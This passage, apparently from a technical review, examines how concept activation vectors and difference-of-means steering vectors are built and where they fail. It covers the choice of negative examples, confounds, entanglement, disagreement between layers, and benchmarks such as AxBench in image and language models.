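Jorgensen and colleagues added vectors for simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, to the activations of the model GPT-J. Subtracting the general average from the vectors raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% in one layer, but didn't help in every layer. The offset from the origin was much smaller in the Llama-2 models than in GPT-J, so leaving out the negatives may do more harm in some networks than in others.

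The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes subtracting a general average as an improvement, while Lee and colleagues present dropping the negatives as an improvement. Subtracting the mean of a large random set from the mean of the concept examples addresses both concerns, because it removes the offset and the error from the random examples shrinks as the set grows. The user still has to decide which inputs count as ordinary.

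### What to report about the negatives

Readers often cannot reconstruct this decision. The melanoma experiment followed up a 2023 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Yan and colleagues, and Nicolson and colleagues could not tell from the paper which negatives it had used. A user who publishes a TCAV score should state:

- which kind of negatives the CAV used, where they came from, and how many there were in each run;
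- roughly what share of them contain the concept, based on looking through a sample;
- how often likely companions of the concept, such as outdoor scenery, appear in the positives and in the negatives;
- which concepts shared a negative set, or, for a relative CAV, the full list of concepts it was compared with;
- CAV accuracy and the TCAV score for at least one other kind of negative, especially if the sign changes;
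- for an average of positives alone, the score of a random "concept" computed in the same way.

The comparison also belongs in the sentence that gives the result. In the sofa example, "stripes lower the sofa score" would mislead most readers. A more accurate report would be: "The TCAV score of stripes for 'sofa' is 1 when the striped photographs are compared with unstriped outdoor photographs, and 0 when they are compared with unstriped indoor ones. Most of the striped photographs were taken outdoors."

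## Does the direction stand for the concept the user meant?

A CAV can fail to represent its concept in two ways. If the layer doesn't encode the concept in a form that a flat boundary can capture, the classifier does badly on new pictures, so the user can see that something is wrong. But the classifier may instead learn something that usually accompanies the concept, such as the grass around horses. It then does well on new pictures too, because most new pictures of horses also show grass. The significance test doesn't reveal this problem either, since every retraining uses the same horse pictures.

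### A horse detector trained without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far such companions can take a classifier, using a late layer of ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For horses, they:

1. trained an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without;
2. ran it on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them as horses;
3. trained a second classifier to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 negatives;
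4. tested both classifiers on the same new pictures, 100 with horses and 100 without.

Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time on average. The second classifiers were right 74% of the time, although their training pictures contained no example of the concept. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". The false positives give some idea of what the classifiers had learned. Those for "building" tended to show sky, those for "car" showed roads and buildings, and those for "dog" showed other animals.

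An accuracy of 74% would satisfy many users, so high CAV accuracy does not show concept alignment. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much grass contributes to an ordinary horse CAV, because the false positives were selected using the first classifier. If pictures without horses varied equally in every direction of the activation space and the first CAV were perfect, the false positives would lie unusually far along that CAV but be otherwise typical. A difference of means computed from them would then point the same way as the original CAV, and the second classifier would do well even if grass had no influence. The two CAVs also share their negatives, which tends to make them more similar.

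Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting from each CAV its component along the corresponding false-positive CAV. For "car", pictures generated to match the corrected CAV showed much less road and vegetation. But if some false positives share real features with cars, the subtraction removes those features too. A simpler option is to add the false positives to the negative set and retrain.

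### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement that don't depend on ordinary accuracy.

**Hard accuracy** is a classifier's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test picture with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept. A classifier that relied on grass in the background should fail this test.

**The segmentation score** is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside the object's outline. It is computed by multiplying the CAV's weights by the activation at each position and adding up the products.

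**Augmentation robustness** measures how little the CAV responds when a picture changes in a way that leaves the concept in place, such as a mirror image, a greyscale copy, added noise or a new background. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the CAV and the resulting change in the activation of picture *i*, the robustness over *n* pictures is

$$R = 1-\frac{|\cos\theta_1|+\dots+|\cos\theta_n|}{n}.$$

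They compared several ways of computing a CAV from 50 positive and 50 negative examples. One uses the objects' outlines to train weights that predict whether each position belongs to the object. Another averages the resulting vector with the one from logistic regression.

| Method | Activations | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
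| Logistic regression | Flattened | 83% | 55% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | Pooled | 85% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | Flattened | 80% | 54% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means | Pooled | 82% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Outlines | Flattened | 63% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Outlines | Pooled | 73% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Average of both | Flattened | 83% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Average of both | Pooled | 85% | 59% | 0.21 | 0.97 |

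On pictures with new backgrounds, the two most common methods did little better than guessing. Pooling and outlines both helped. Pooling forces the classifier to give a unit the same weight everywhere in the picture, which suits a convolutional network and makes the classifier less able to fit accidental features of the examples. Outlines direct the classifier to the object, but the user needs a mask for every picture. The resulting CAVs also tended to favour surface features, such as the shine of car bodies.

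Each measurement has a weakness. A horse pasted into a kitchen has unnatural edges, which may stop the network from recognising it. Pasting horses from one meadow into another would show how much the pasting itself reduces accuracy. A segmentation score is hard to interpret without knowing the object's size, because evenly spread evidence would score 0.16 for an object that fills 16% of the picture. A useless vector can score well on robustness, because in a layer with 100,000 numbers, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any change and would typically score about 0.997.

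### When more examples help

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10 to 250 pictures in each set. Logistic regression and the outline method kept getting more accurate with more pictures. The difference of means was already accurate with small sets, but its accuracy did not improve with larger ones. As the sets grew, it became less robust, and its CAVs for different concepts became more alike.

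They attribute this to how averages treat exceptions. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the average. A classifier can learn from that picture that grass is not essential, and it can learn more from further exceptions.

This seems to conflict with Pahde and colleagues' finding that the difference of means lies closer to a concept's true direction, but their test pictures came in pairs that differed only in the concept, so the average could not pick up other features that usually accompany it. Ordinary photographs of horses differ from other photographs in many ways. The difference of means is therefore a good choice for matched sets or very small ones, while a classifier can make better use of a large, varied set whose examples the user cannot match.

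### Red triangles

Real photographs rarely come with a record of what a network should use. Nicolson and colleagues therefore created Elements, a collection of artificial pictures that each contain four coloured, textured shapes. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". They trained a small network on each of three versions:

- in version 1, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely;
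- in version 2, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be blue or green;
- in version 3, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in version 1 and a slight positive similarity in version 2. In version 3, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. This is called entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also responds to another.

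Entanglement changed the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles" in version 1, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In version 2, red also had a high score, although the class is not defined by colour.

A layer with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose one unit gives the share of shapes that are red and the other the share that are triangles, and that all permitted combinations are equally common. The positive pictures for "red" contain four red shapes, which in version 2 must all be triangles. The difference of means is then

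$$\begin{aligned}\text{version 1:}\quad & (1, 0.25)-(0.33, 0.25)=(0.67, 0)\\ \text{version 2:}\quad & (1, 1)-(0.11, 0.33)=(0.89, 0.67).\end{aligned}$$

If the logit for "striped triangles" depends only on the triangle unit, with a gradient of (0, 1), colour does not affect it in either version. Yet the sensitivity to "red" is 0 in version 1 and 0.67 in version 2.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network can recognise striped triangles of other colours. But in version 2, every red striped shape is a striped triangle, so the network could also use red as extra evidence without making a mistake. A picture of a red striped square could be used to test this, but version 2 contains none.

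They also found that CAVs for different colours had negative similarities, and suggest that the network represents "red" partly as "not blue and not green". The example sets alone could produce these similarities, as with relative CAVs, because the random negative examples are an even mix of all the colours. That would give two colour CAVs a cosine of −0.5 with three colours and −0.2 with six. The similarities were weaker in a version of Elements with six colours.

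### Entanglement in real pictures

In CelebA, a celebrity photo collection, beards and neckties appear almost only on men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that the CAVs for beards and neckties pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers moved an image generator's activations along the necktie CAV, the faces also gained moustaches. The paper proposes adjusting such CAVs after training to make them perpendicular. However, perpendicular vectors don't necessarily match the intended concepts any better, especially if the network uses shared features to represent both.

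*ICON decomposition* tested whether CAVs assign importance to something absent from a network's training data. The researchers trained a skin-cancer network on pictures without an artificial microscope frame, then added the frame to some of the melanoma pictures used to examine the network. Both a classifier-based CAV and a difference of means gave the frame considerable importance. In a similar test with timestamps, the share of total importance that the classifier-based CAV gave to timestamps varied between 0.5% and 11% as the collection of pictures used to examine the network changed, even though the network stayed the same.

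Their alternative considers all labelled concepts and the class together. It calculates how much of the variation in the activations each one explains, and assigns any shared part to the one with the largest weight. It attributed less than 1% to the frame and the timestamps. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it can also miss a concept the network uses if that concept overlaps with one that has a larger weight. The correct figure for the frame may not be exactly zero, because an unfamiliar black frame could affect a network's predictions even if the network never learned to rely on it.

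### Stripes on the left

If all the positive pictures show stripes on the left, a CAV from flattened activations may represent "stripes on the left". To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues measure the length of the CAV's weights at each position, which they call a spatial norm. For a CAV trained on pictures with red shapes only on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero elsewhere. When the shapes could appear anywhere, the norms were even on average. Individual CAVs for stripes in ResNet50 still had uneven patterns, which evened out when averaged over 30 CAVs.

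A concept's position in the example images also affected the scores. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, CAVs for stripes or triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while CAVs for the same concepts on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. Someone whose examples all had stripes on the right could wrongly conclude that the class didn't depend on stripes.

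Pooling prevents this mistake because it discards position. It also prevents the user from discovering that the network treats the two sides differently.

### Layers that disagree

Nicolson and colleagues computed CAVs for "cross" in the Elements dataset and tested them on the class "solid red squares". Judged by the score, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in both layers, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either result. In ResNet50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no clear influence in earlier ones.

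Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs in different layers consistent if, for every picture, adding the earlier CAV to the activation in its layer shifts the later layer's activation by exactly the later CAV. They prove that this requires the layers in between to compute a linear function plus a part that repeats each time the earlier CAV is added.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Suppose the step adds 1 to a unit, and the next layer replaces negative values with zero. A value of 2 becomes 3, so the output rises by 1, but a value of −3 becomes −2, so the output stays at 0. No single vector added in the later layer can reproduce both changes. When Nicolson and colleagues searched for the best possible match in ResNet50, some error always remained. Ordinary CAVs matched less well than the best match they found, but better than CAVs from random pictures.

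Layers can fail this strict condition and still usually give TCAV scores on the same side of neutral. Nicolson and colleagues measured this agreement with a score that is 1 when all layers put a concept on the same side and 0 when they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 pairs of concepts and classes in ResNet50, tested in eight layers. If each of the eight layers picked a side at random, the average would be about 0.27. Still, 14% of the ResNet50 pairs scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

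Some of the disagreement between layers comes from the method used to estimate the direction. *E-TCAV* compared the scores from several late layers with those from the layer just before the output, measuring agreement as 1 minus the average difference in score. For Inception V3 and skin pictures, agreement in the four nearest layers was 0.95 to 1.00 using the difference of means and 0.69 to 0.79 using an SVM. For ImageNet, the difference of means often did worse than the SVM. In one ResNet50 layer, its agreement was 0.66, compared with 0.93 for the SVM.

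A CAV that scores the same in every layer may still represent a different concept from the one the user meant. *E-TCAV* also studied networks that distinguish blond hair from other hair in CelebA. The necktie CAV computed with the difference of means scored 1.00 for "not blond" in every layer tested. The paper takes this as a sign that the CAV had the right direction, because more than 99% of the blond people in the collection wear no tie. But nearly everyone with a tie is a man, so a CAV that represented men could have produced the same scores.

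*GCAV* (2025) proposes combining a concept's vectors from different layers into a single vector. With the original TCAV method, every concept tested on GoogLeNet scored high for "zebra" in one layer, and the combined vector gave much steadier results. But if the layers encode different aspects of a concept, combining their vectors hides the difference from the user.

### When someone else supplies the examples

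Small changes to the example pictures can also change a TCAV result. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023), call the small set of examples a "single point of failure". They showed that someone could make an irrelevant concept appear important, or an important one appear irrelevant, by altering the examples without changing the network. Random noise added to the examples also shifted the scores.

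This matters when a company supplies both a network and the examples that supposedly show it to be fair, or when many people download the same concept collection. Looking through the pictures may not reveal subtle changes, so an auditor should get the originals from a trusted source, or collect a separate set and check whether it leads to the same conclusion. The effect of noise suggests that unintentional differences could also influence the CAV, such as differences in compression or resizing when the positive pictures come from one website and the negatives from another.

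### What the checks can miss

To check a CAV, the user can rank new pictures by how closely their activations match it and look at the top of the list. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of neckties using a CAV for "model women", and the top three all showed women in neckties. Sorting can reveal an obvious bias, but the top pictures often contain both the concept and things that usually appear with it. For "car", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found street scenes at the top, which a good car CAV might also select. Pictures without the concept are more informative, because if empty roads rank high, the CAV responds to roads.

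**Visualising the CAV.** An algorithm starts from random pixels and changes them until the network's activation matches the CAV as closely as possible. Kim and colleagues obtained recognisable patterns for knitted fabric and two breeds of dog. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw water in the pictures for "boat" and grass or hay in those for "horse". These pictures are often hard to interpret, and a user who expects stripes may see them in any wavy pattern. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also cite evidence that networks process synthetic pictures differently from natural ones.

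The calculation behind the segmentation score can also produce a map of where the evidence for a concept lies in a single picture. For "building", these maps often highlighted the upper corners, perhaps because the classifier relied on whether sky was visible. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues say this was not easy to see in the other visualisations. A map can't separate properties that occupy the same place, such as a horse's shape and its brown coat. It is also less precise than it looks, because each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the picture.

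**Comparing related concepts.** A table of similarities between CAVs can reveal unexpected pairs. In ResNet50, Nicolson and colleagues found that the "sidewalk" and "hedge" CAVs were similar, and many of their hedge pictures included a path or road. The table only covers concepts for which the user has examples, so someone who never makes a CAV for "path" won't find out that the hedge CAV responds to paths. A shared negative set can also make CAVs similar, as in the melanoma experiment.

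If testing several layers gives conflicting scores, the user has reason not to draw a firm conclusion. But another feature that appears alongside the concept throughout the positive examples can affect every layer in the same way, as the neckties may have done.

Mirroring the example images can remove a bias towards one side, and changing their backgrounds can separate horses from grass. In the melanoma network, flipping the examples made the CAVs for dark picture borders more accurate. Users can only test changes that they can think of and make. If they use the same change to train and test a CAV, passing the test is little evidence of how the CAV handles other changes.

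A CAV can be tested on classes where the right answer is known. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a CAV for "dog" should raise their scores more often than those of other classes. With every method that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried, the CAV raised dog-breed scores for about 70% of pictures, compared with about 50% for most other classes. Several late layers showed no such difference, even though concepts are usually easier to separate there. This test detects a CAV that is clearly wrong, but one that stands for "furry animal" instead of "dog" might still pass.

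### The case for keeping CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues think CAVs are still worth using despite these problems. They argue that users can detect entanglement, dependence on position and disagreement between layers, and learn about the network from them. Kim and colleagues likewise call it "natural" for related concepts to have similar CAVs, and they use this similarity in their relative CAVs.

Some of these properties are useful. A user can make separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right to find out whether a network treats the two sides alike. Differences between layers can show how a representation develops. When Nicolson and colleagues visualised the "car" CAVs in ResNet50, they saw box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars in later ones. TCAV scores may therefore differ between these layers and still be correct, because they measure different things.

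This defence works best when the user can vary the examples. If the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" are similar, the cause could be the network or the pictures. Making a new CAV for "red" from red squares and circles would help to show which. If the new CAV still resembled the triangle CAV, the network would probably be linking the two concepts. The user could also skip the CAV and show the network a striped red square and a striped blue triangle, to see which raises the logit for "striped triangles".

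## How does the approach work in language models?

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It generates text one token at a time. Each layer computes an activation for every token, so a sentence of 12 tokens has 12 activations at each layer. The user has to choose one or average several. Most of the studies below use the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to.

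With text, a user can also rewrite a sentence so that the concept changes and almost everything else stays the same. This gives matched negatives, which users of image classifiers can rarely obtain.

### Which token to use

In most current language models, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation for "bar" is the same in both, because the words that clarify its meaning come later. A user who wants a direction for pubs has to take the activation from a later token.

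Some older models, such as RoBERTa, pass information both forward and backward through a text. Nejadgholi and colleagues used RoBERTa for their abuse classifiers and took the activation of a special marker at the start of each post, which summarises the whole post. In a forward-only model, that marker would carry no information about the rest of the post.

The best choice of tokens to take activations from depends on the concept and the layer. For a named thing, such as Jupiter, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) averages the activations of the name's tokens. It studies early layers, where the model has not yet passed the information on to other positions. The last token is a natural choice for a property of a whole sentence, but its activation also reflects which token it is and what the model is about to write.

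Averaging activations over many tokens suits concepts that show up throughout a text, such as tone. Many tokens, such as "the", have little to do with the concept. If these tokens have the same average activation in both sets, they shorten the difference of means without changing its direction, as random pictures do in a positive set.

### From polite requests to a direction

Suppose a user wants a direction for politeness. The user could:

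1. write pairs of requests, such as "Could you please send me the report?" and "Send me the report.";
2. run every request through the model and record the activation of its last token at one layer;
3. subtract the blunt activation from the polite one in each pair;
4. average these differences.

The result is the ordinary difference of means, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{q}_i\right)=\bar{\mathbf{z}}_P-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_N,$$

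where $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{q}_i$ are the polite and blunt activations in pair *i*. As Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out, the vector does not depend on which positive goes with which negative. Pairing helps because it puts the same topics in both sets.

To see the effect, imagine a layer with three units. One responds to politeness, one to office topics, and one has a value of a tenth of the number of words:

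| Request | Polite version | Blunt version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you please send me the report? / Send me the report. | (1, 0.9, 0.7) | (0, 0.9, 0.4) | (1, 0, 0.3) |
| Would you mind passing the salt? / Pass the salt. | (1, 0.1, 0.6) | (0, 0.1, 0.3) | (1, 0, 0.3) |
| Could you possibly turn the music down? / Turn the music down. | (1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (1, 0, 0.3) |

The topic cancels in every pair. If the polite requests had come from office emails and the blunt ones from messages to friends, the second entry would have been large. Some published pairs have this weakness. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went", so the medium and the reader differ as well as the formality.

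Every polite version is three words longer than its blunt version, so the difference in length does not cancel, and adding more pairs of this kind would not help. The user could replace the blunt version with "You need to send me the report", which has seven words, the same as the polite one. But it ends in a full stop and the polite one ends in a question mark, so the last tokens would differ for a reason other than politeness. Adding polite statements ("I would be grateful for the report.") and rude questions ("Where on earth is the report?") would fix this. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that positive and negative texts often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and how they frame the task, so the direction may encode any of these differences.

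The strictest pairs differ in a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a language model to choose 100 subjects for each concept and puts them into sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to write pairs the same way when it needs a direction for a concept such as gender. Such pairs leave little room for confounds, but they tie the concept to particular words. A direction from "happy" and "sad" may respond weakly to a story about someone who has just won a prize if there is no mention of happiness in it.

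Unlike unpaired sets, pairs also let the user check how consistent the examples are, because each pair has its own difference. Braun computed the cosine similarity between these differences and their average for 36 sets of questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Each pair was one question with two opposite answers. The differences pointed in similar directions in some sets but were scattered in others, and scatter suggests that no single direction describes the concept well. Differences that agree can still share a confound, as in the table above, where all three pairs agree perfectly, including on length.

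### From hand-picked posts to examples written by a model

Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted TCAV to text in 2022, defining each concept with 100 hand-picked posts. The scores depended on where the posts came from. For the classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, implicit anti-Asian abuse had an average TCAV score of 0.00 with examples from one collection and 0.32 with examples from another.

They also used the method to choose new training data. They averaged each candidate post with a few explicitly abusive ones and checked whether the TCAV score dropped, which would suggest that the classifier did not yet recognise that kind of abuse. Adding the 3,000 posts with the lowest scores raised the classifier's F1 score on mostly implicit abuse from 0.27 to 0.61, compared with 0.54 for adding the 4,000 posts it was least confident about and 0.58 for adding the whole collection of 16,000.

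Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to general-purpose language models in *Representation Engineering*. They named the field for its focus on representations, meaning patterns across many neurons, rather than on individual neurons and their connections. In their basic method, they prompt the model to consider the amount of a concept in a text, and end the prompt just before the model would state the amount. The activation of the last token then reflects the model's assessment of the whole text. They take differences between such activations and find the direction along which these differences vary most.

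The question directs the model's attention to the concept, so even unlabeled texts can work. But the direction might partly represent the answer to the question, such as "a lot", instead of the concept. The direction of greatest variation may also represent a topic if the texts vary more in topic than in the concept. For a process such as honesty, Zou and colleagues compare a prompt that requires the process with a reference prompt that does not.

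In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced persona vectors, a method that removes most of the work of collecting examples. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a character trait. It automatically generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, and takes the difference between the average activations in the two groups. The user still has to check what it generates, because if the prompts for "politeness" mostly produce apologies, the vector will represent apologising.

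In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to 1,036 concepts, each with a named opposite, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, a person finalised a description of one or two sentences. A language model then invented a setting and characters and wrote two stories, one for each side. Across five languages, ten genres and two writer models, this produced 1,000 stories per side at a cost of about $0.48 per pair. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations over each story after its first 50 tokens, then took the difference between the two sides' means. They did this in three families of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

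They used AUROC to measure how well the vectors separated new stories. AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5. When they computed vectors from one writer's stories and tested them on the other's, the median AUROC was at least 0.993. But the two writers' vectors had a median cosine similarity of only about 0.87. The similarity was higher when they left out a language (about 0.95) or a genre (about 0.92), although those comparisons used fewer stories. So the choice of writer affected the direction more than the language or the genre did.

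Stories written to illustrate a concept may express it more plainly than ordinary text, so Scherbakov and colleagues ran the vectors on 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from the web, and had another language model judge the highest-ranked texts. Every vector found at least one real example of its concept in every family of models, and about 99% found at least 16. This is good evidence that the vectors work beyond the stories. However, a vector for a related concept could also find some correct examples, and Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

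### How many texts are enough

As with images, a direction can classify well long before it becomes stable. Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from separate sets of stories. The ranges below cover the three families of models:

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine similarity between two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8, not paired | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128, not paired | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
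| 250, paired | – | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500, paired | – | 0.994–0.995 |

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much pairing helps. If random error in the squared length of a vector is inversely proportional to the number of stories, extrapolating from the similarity at 8 stories gives 0.91 to 0.93 at 128, which matches the observed values, and 0.95 to 0.97 at 250. The paired sets reached 0.99, so pairing seems to have removed about three quarters of the random error.

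The variance of a difference of means explains why. With *n* pairs, it is

$$\frac{V_P+V_N-2C}{n},$$

where $V_P$ and $V_N$ are the total variances in the two sets, and $C$ is the total covariance between the two members of a pair. If three quarters of the variance comes from things that both stories share, such as the setting and the characters, $C$ cancels three quarters of the total. A user would then need only a quarter as many texts.

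Other studies recommend different numbers. Braun found that, for most of the 36 sets of questions, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. However, the 500 pairs included the 150. Vectors from two separate sets of 150 would be less similar, at about 0.86 for a set of questions that just reached 0.95. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) compared language vectors computed from 100 sentences with those from 1,000 sentences that included the same 100. The lowest similarity for any language ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 across models. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) found that a small sample was enough to identify the direction of an Arabic dialect, and that about 4,000 examples gave practically the same vector as 12,000.

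The number of stories needed depends heavily on the concept. In the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, vectors took more stories to stabilize when the two sides used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were all among the slowest 5% in every model. A pilot with eight stories per side gave a good indication of which concepts would need more.

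### Which opposite to choose

Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a concept has no direction until the user names its opposite, and they use calm as an example. An earlier study by Sofroniew and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Most other emotions are unpleasant, so a vector for calm computed this way would mostly represent pleasantness. Scherbakov and colleagues prefer to compare calm with anxious.

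That comparison is more specific, but anxiety is unpleasant too, so the vector may still include pleasantness. Comparing calm with excitement would avoid this, because both states are pleasant and differ mainly in how stirred up the person is.

The choice of negative examples can also change how a model responds to the vector. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) computed directions for figurative language and added them to a model's activations as it generated text. Replacing the original negatives, which were literal picture captions, with literal sentences from the same source as the figurative ones increased the gain in irony for Qwen3-8B, but changed a 5.8-point gain in metaphor to a 1.8-point loss. The captions differed from the figurative sentences in style as well as in being literal, so some of the original effect may have come from style.

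### Testing whether the direction affects behaviour

Steering means adding a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to a model's activations while it generates text. At each token, the activation $\mathbf{z}$ becomes $\mathbf{z}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is a larger version of the small step used in TCAV, and it tests whether the direction affects the text. If the strength is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

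A successful test does not show which concept a vector represents. Adding the politeness vector from the table might make replies both more polite and longer. Different vectors can also have similar effects. Braun computed directions from seven prompt designs, with or without instructions and worked examples. The directions for the same behaviour differed but worked about equally well overall. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pairs had given similar directions.

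*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of the model Gemma 2, with 72 positive and 72 negative texts for each concept. To test detection, the researchers measured how well each method distinguished new texts with the concept from those without it. To test steering, they gave the model instructions unrelated to the concept, and another model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, for how well it followed the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

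| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |

The linear classifier detected concepts as well as the difference of means but had less than half the effect on behaviour. This fits the analysis by Pahde and colleagues, in which a classifier's weights partly serve to cancel noise and so do not show how the concept appears in the activations.

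The detection scores are less impressive than they look, since counting words did almost as well. The example sets may partly explain why. One language model wrote the positive examples, while the negatives were another model's (Gemma's) ordinary replies to other instructions, and were the same for every concept. A difference of means from these sets therefore also includes differences in how the two models write. The detection test by Wu and colleagues did include some harder negatives, which used a related word in another sense.

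Scherbakov and colleagues used the same kind of rating and got much higher steering scores, between 1.18 and 1.27. Their sets were better matched, but they also asked the model about the theme of each concept, which is easier than bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into a reply about something else. For hardiness and helplessness, for example, they asked whether people can change their circumstances.

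*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the steering test on 500 AxBench concepts. The difference of means scored 0.207 at best. Vectors trained to produce the wanted replies, and added in the same way at every layer, scored 0.867, close to the 0.914 for fine-tuning. The model could therefore be steered by adding vectors, but the average difference between two sets of texts was rarely the right vector to add, so a low score with it doesn't show that the model is insensitive to the concept. The trained vectors are better for controlling a model, but a vector trained to produce mentions of a bridge may not match how the model represents bridges when processing text about them.

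### Supplied examples or discovered features

On AxBench, the difference of means beat the features of sparse autoencoders, which an algorithm finds without concept labels. The size of its lead depends on how the user picks a feature. A feature chosen by its automatically generated label detected the concept poorly. When Wu and colleagues used the same 144 examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the gap therefore came from the labels, which they say often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. The difference of means had a modest lead in steering as well, winning against the labelled feature for 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half.

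Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this comparison was unfair to autoencoders. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens that activated it, then found the tag that best matched the posts with a high share. They kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as the fine-tuning in AxBench, and far better than Wu and colleagues had found.

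Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts that their features matched best, while AxBench fixed the concepts in advance. Their result shows that some features affect behaviour strongly and in line with their labels. A user who wants to study politeness needs to know whether a feature for it exists, which their result doesn't show. Their method also relies on labelled examples and only considers tags with at least 50 posts.

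Supplied examples are a better choice than features when the user can say what the concept is and write well-matched texts. They can define a concept that no feature captures, and adding a concept requires no retraining. They do worse when the two sets of texts differ in some unnoticed way, such as who wrote them, or when nobody knows which concept to look for. A user can also combine the two methods by using a small set of examples to find a feature and then reading the texts that activate it most.

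Both approaches are popular partly because researchers believe single neurons are hard to interpret. Jørgensen and Hansen give the standard reason, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to respond to several.

If most neurons turned out to have one main role, there would be less need to train an autoencoder, because users could browse the neurons themselves for candidate concepts. Users would still have much the same reason to supply examples, because several neurons might share a role, and a neuron's role might not match the user's concept. Politeness, for instance, might involve separate neurons for "please", for apologies and for formal greetings, and the user would need examples to find them. The examples would also become easier to check. The user could compute the difference of means over the neurons' values instead of the residual stream,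 and look at the neurons with the largest weights. A neuron for question marks near the top of the list would show that the polite texts contained more questions than the other texts.
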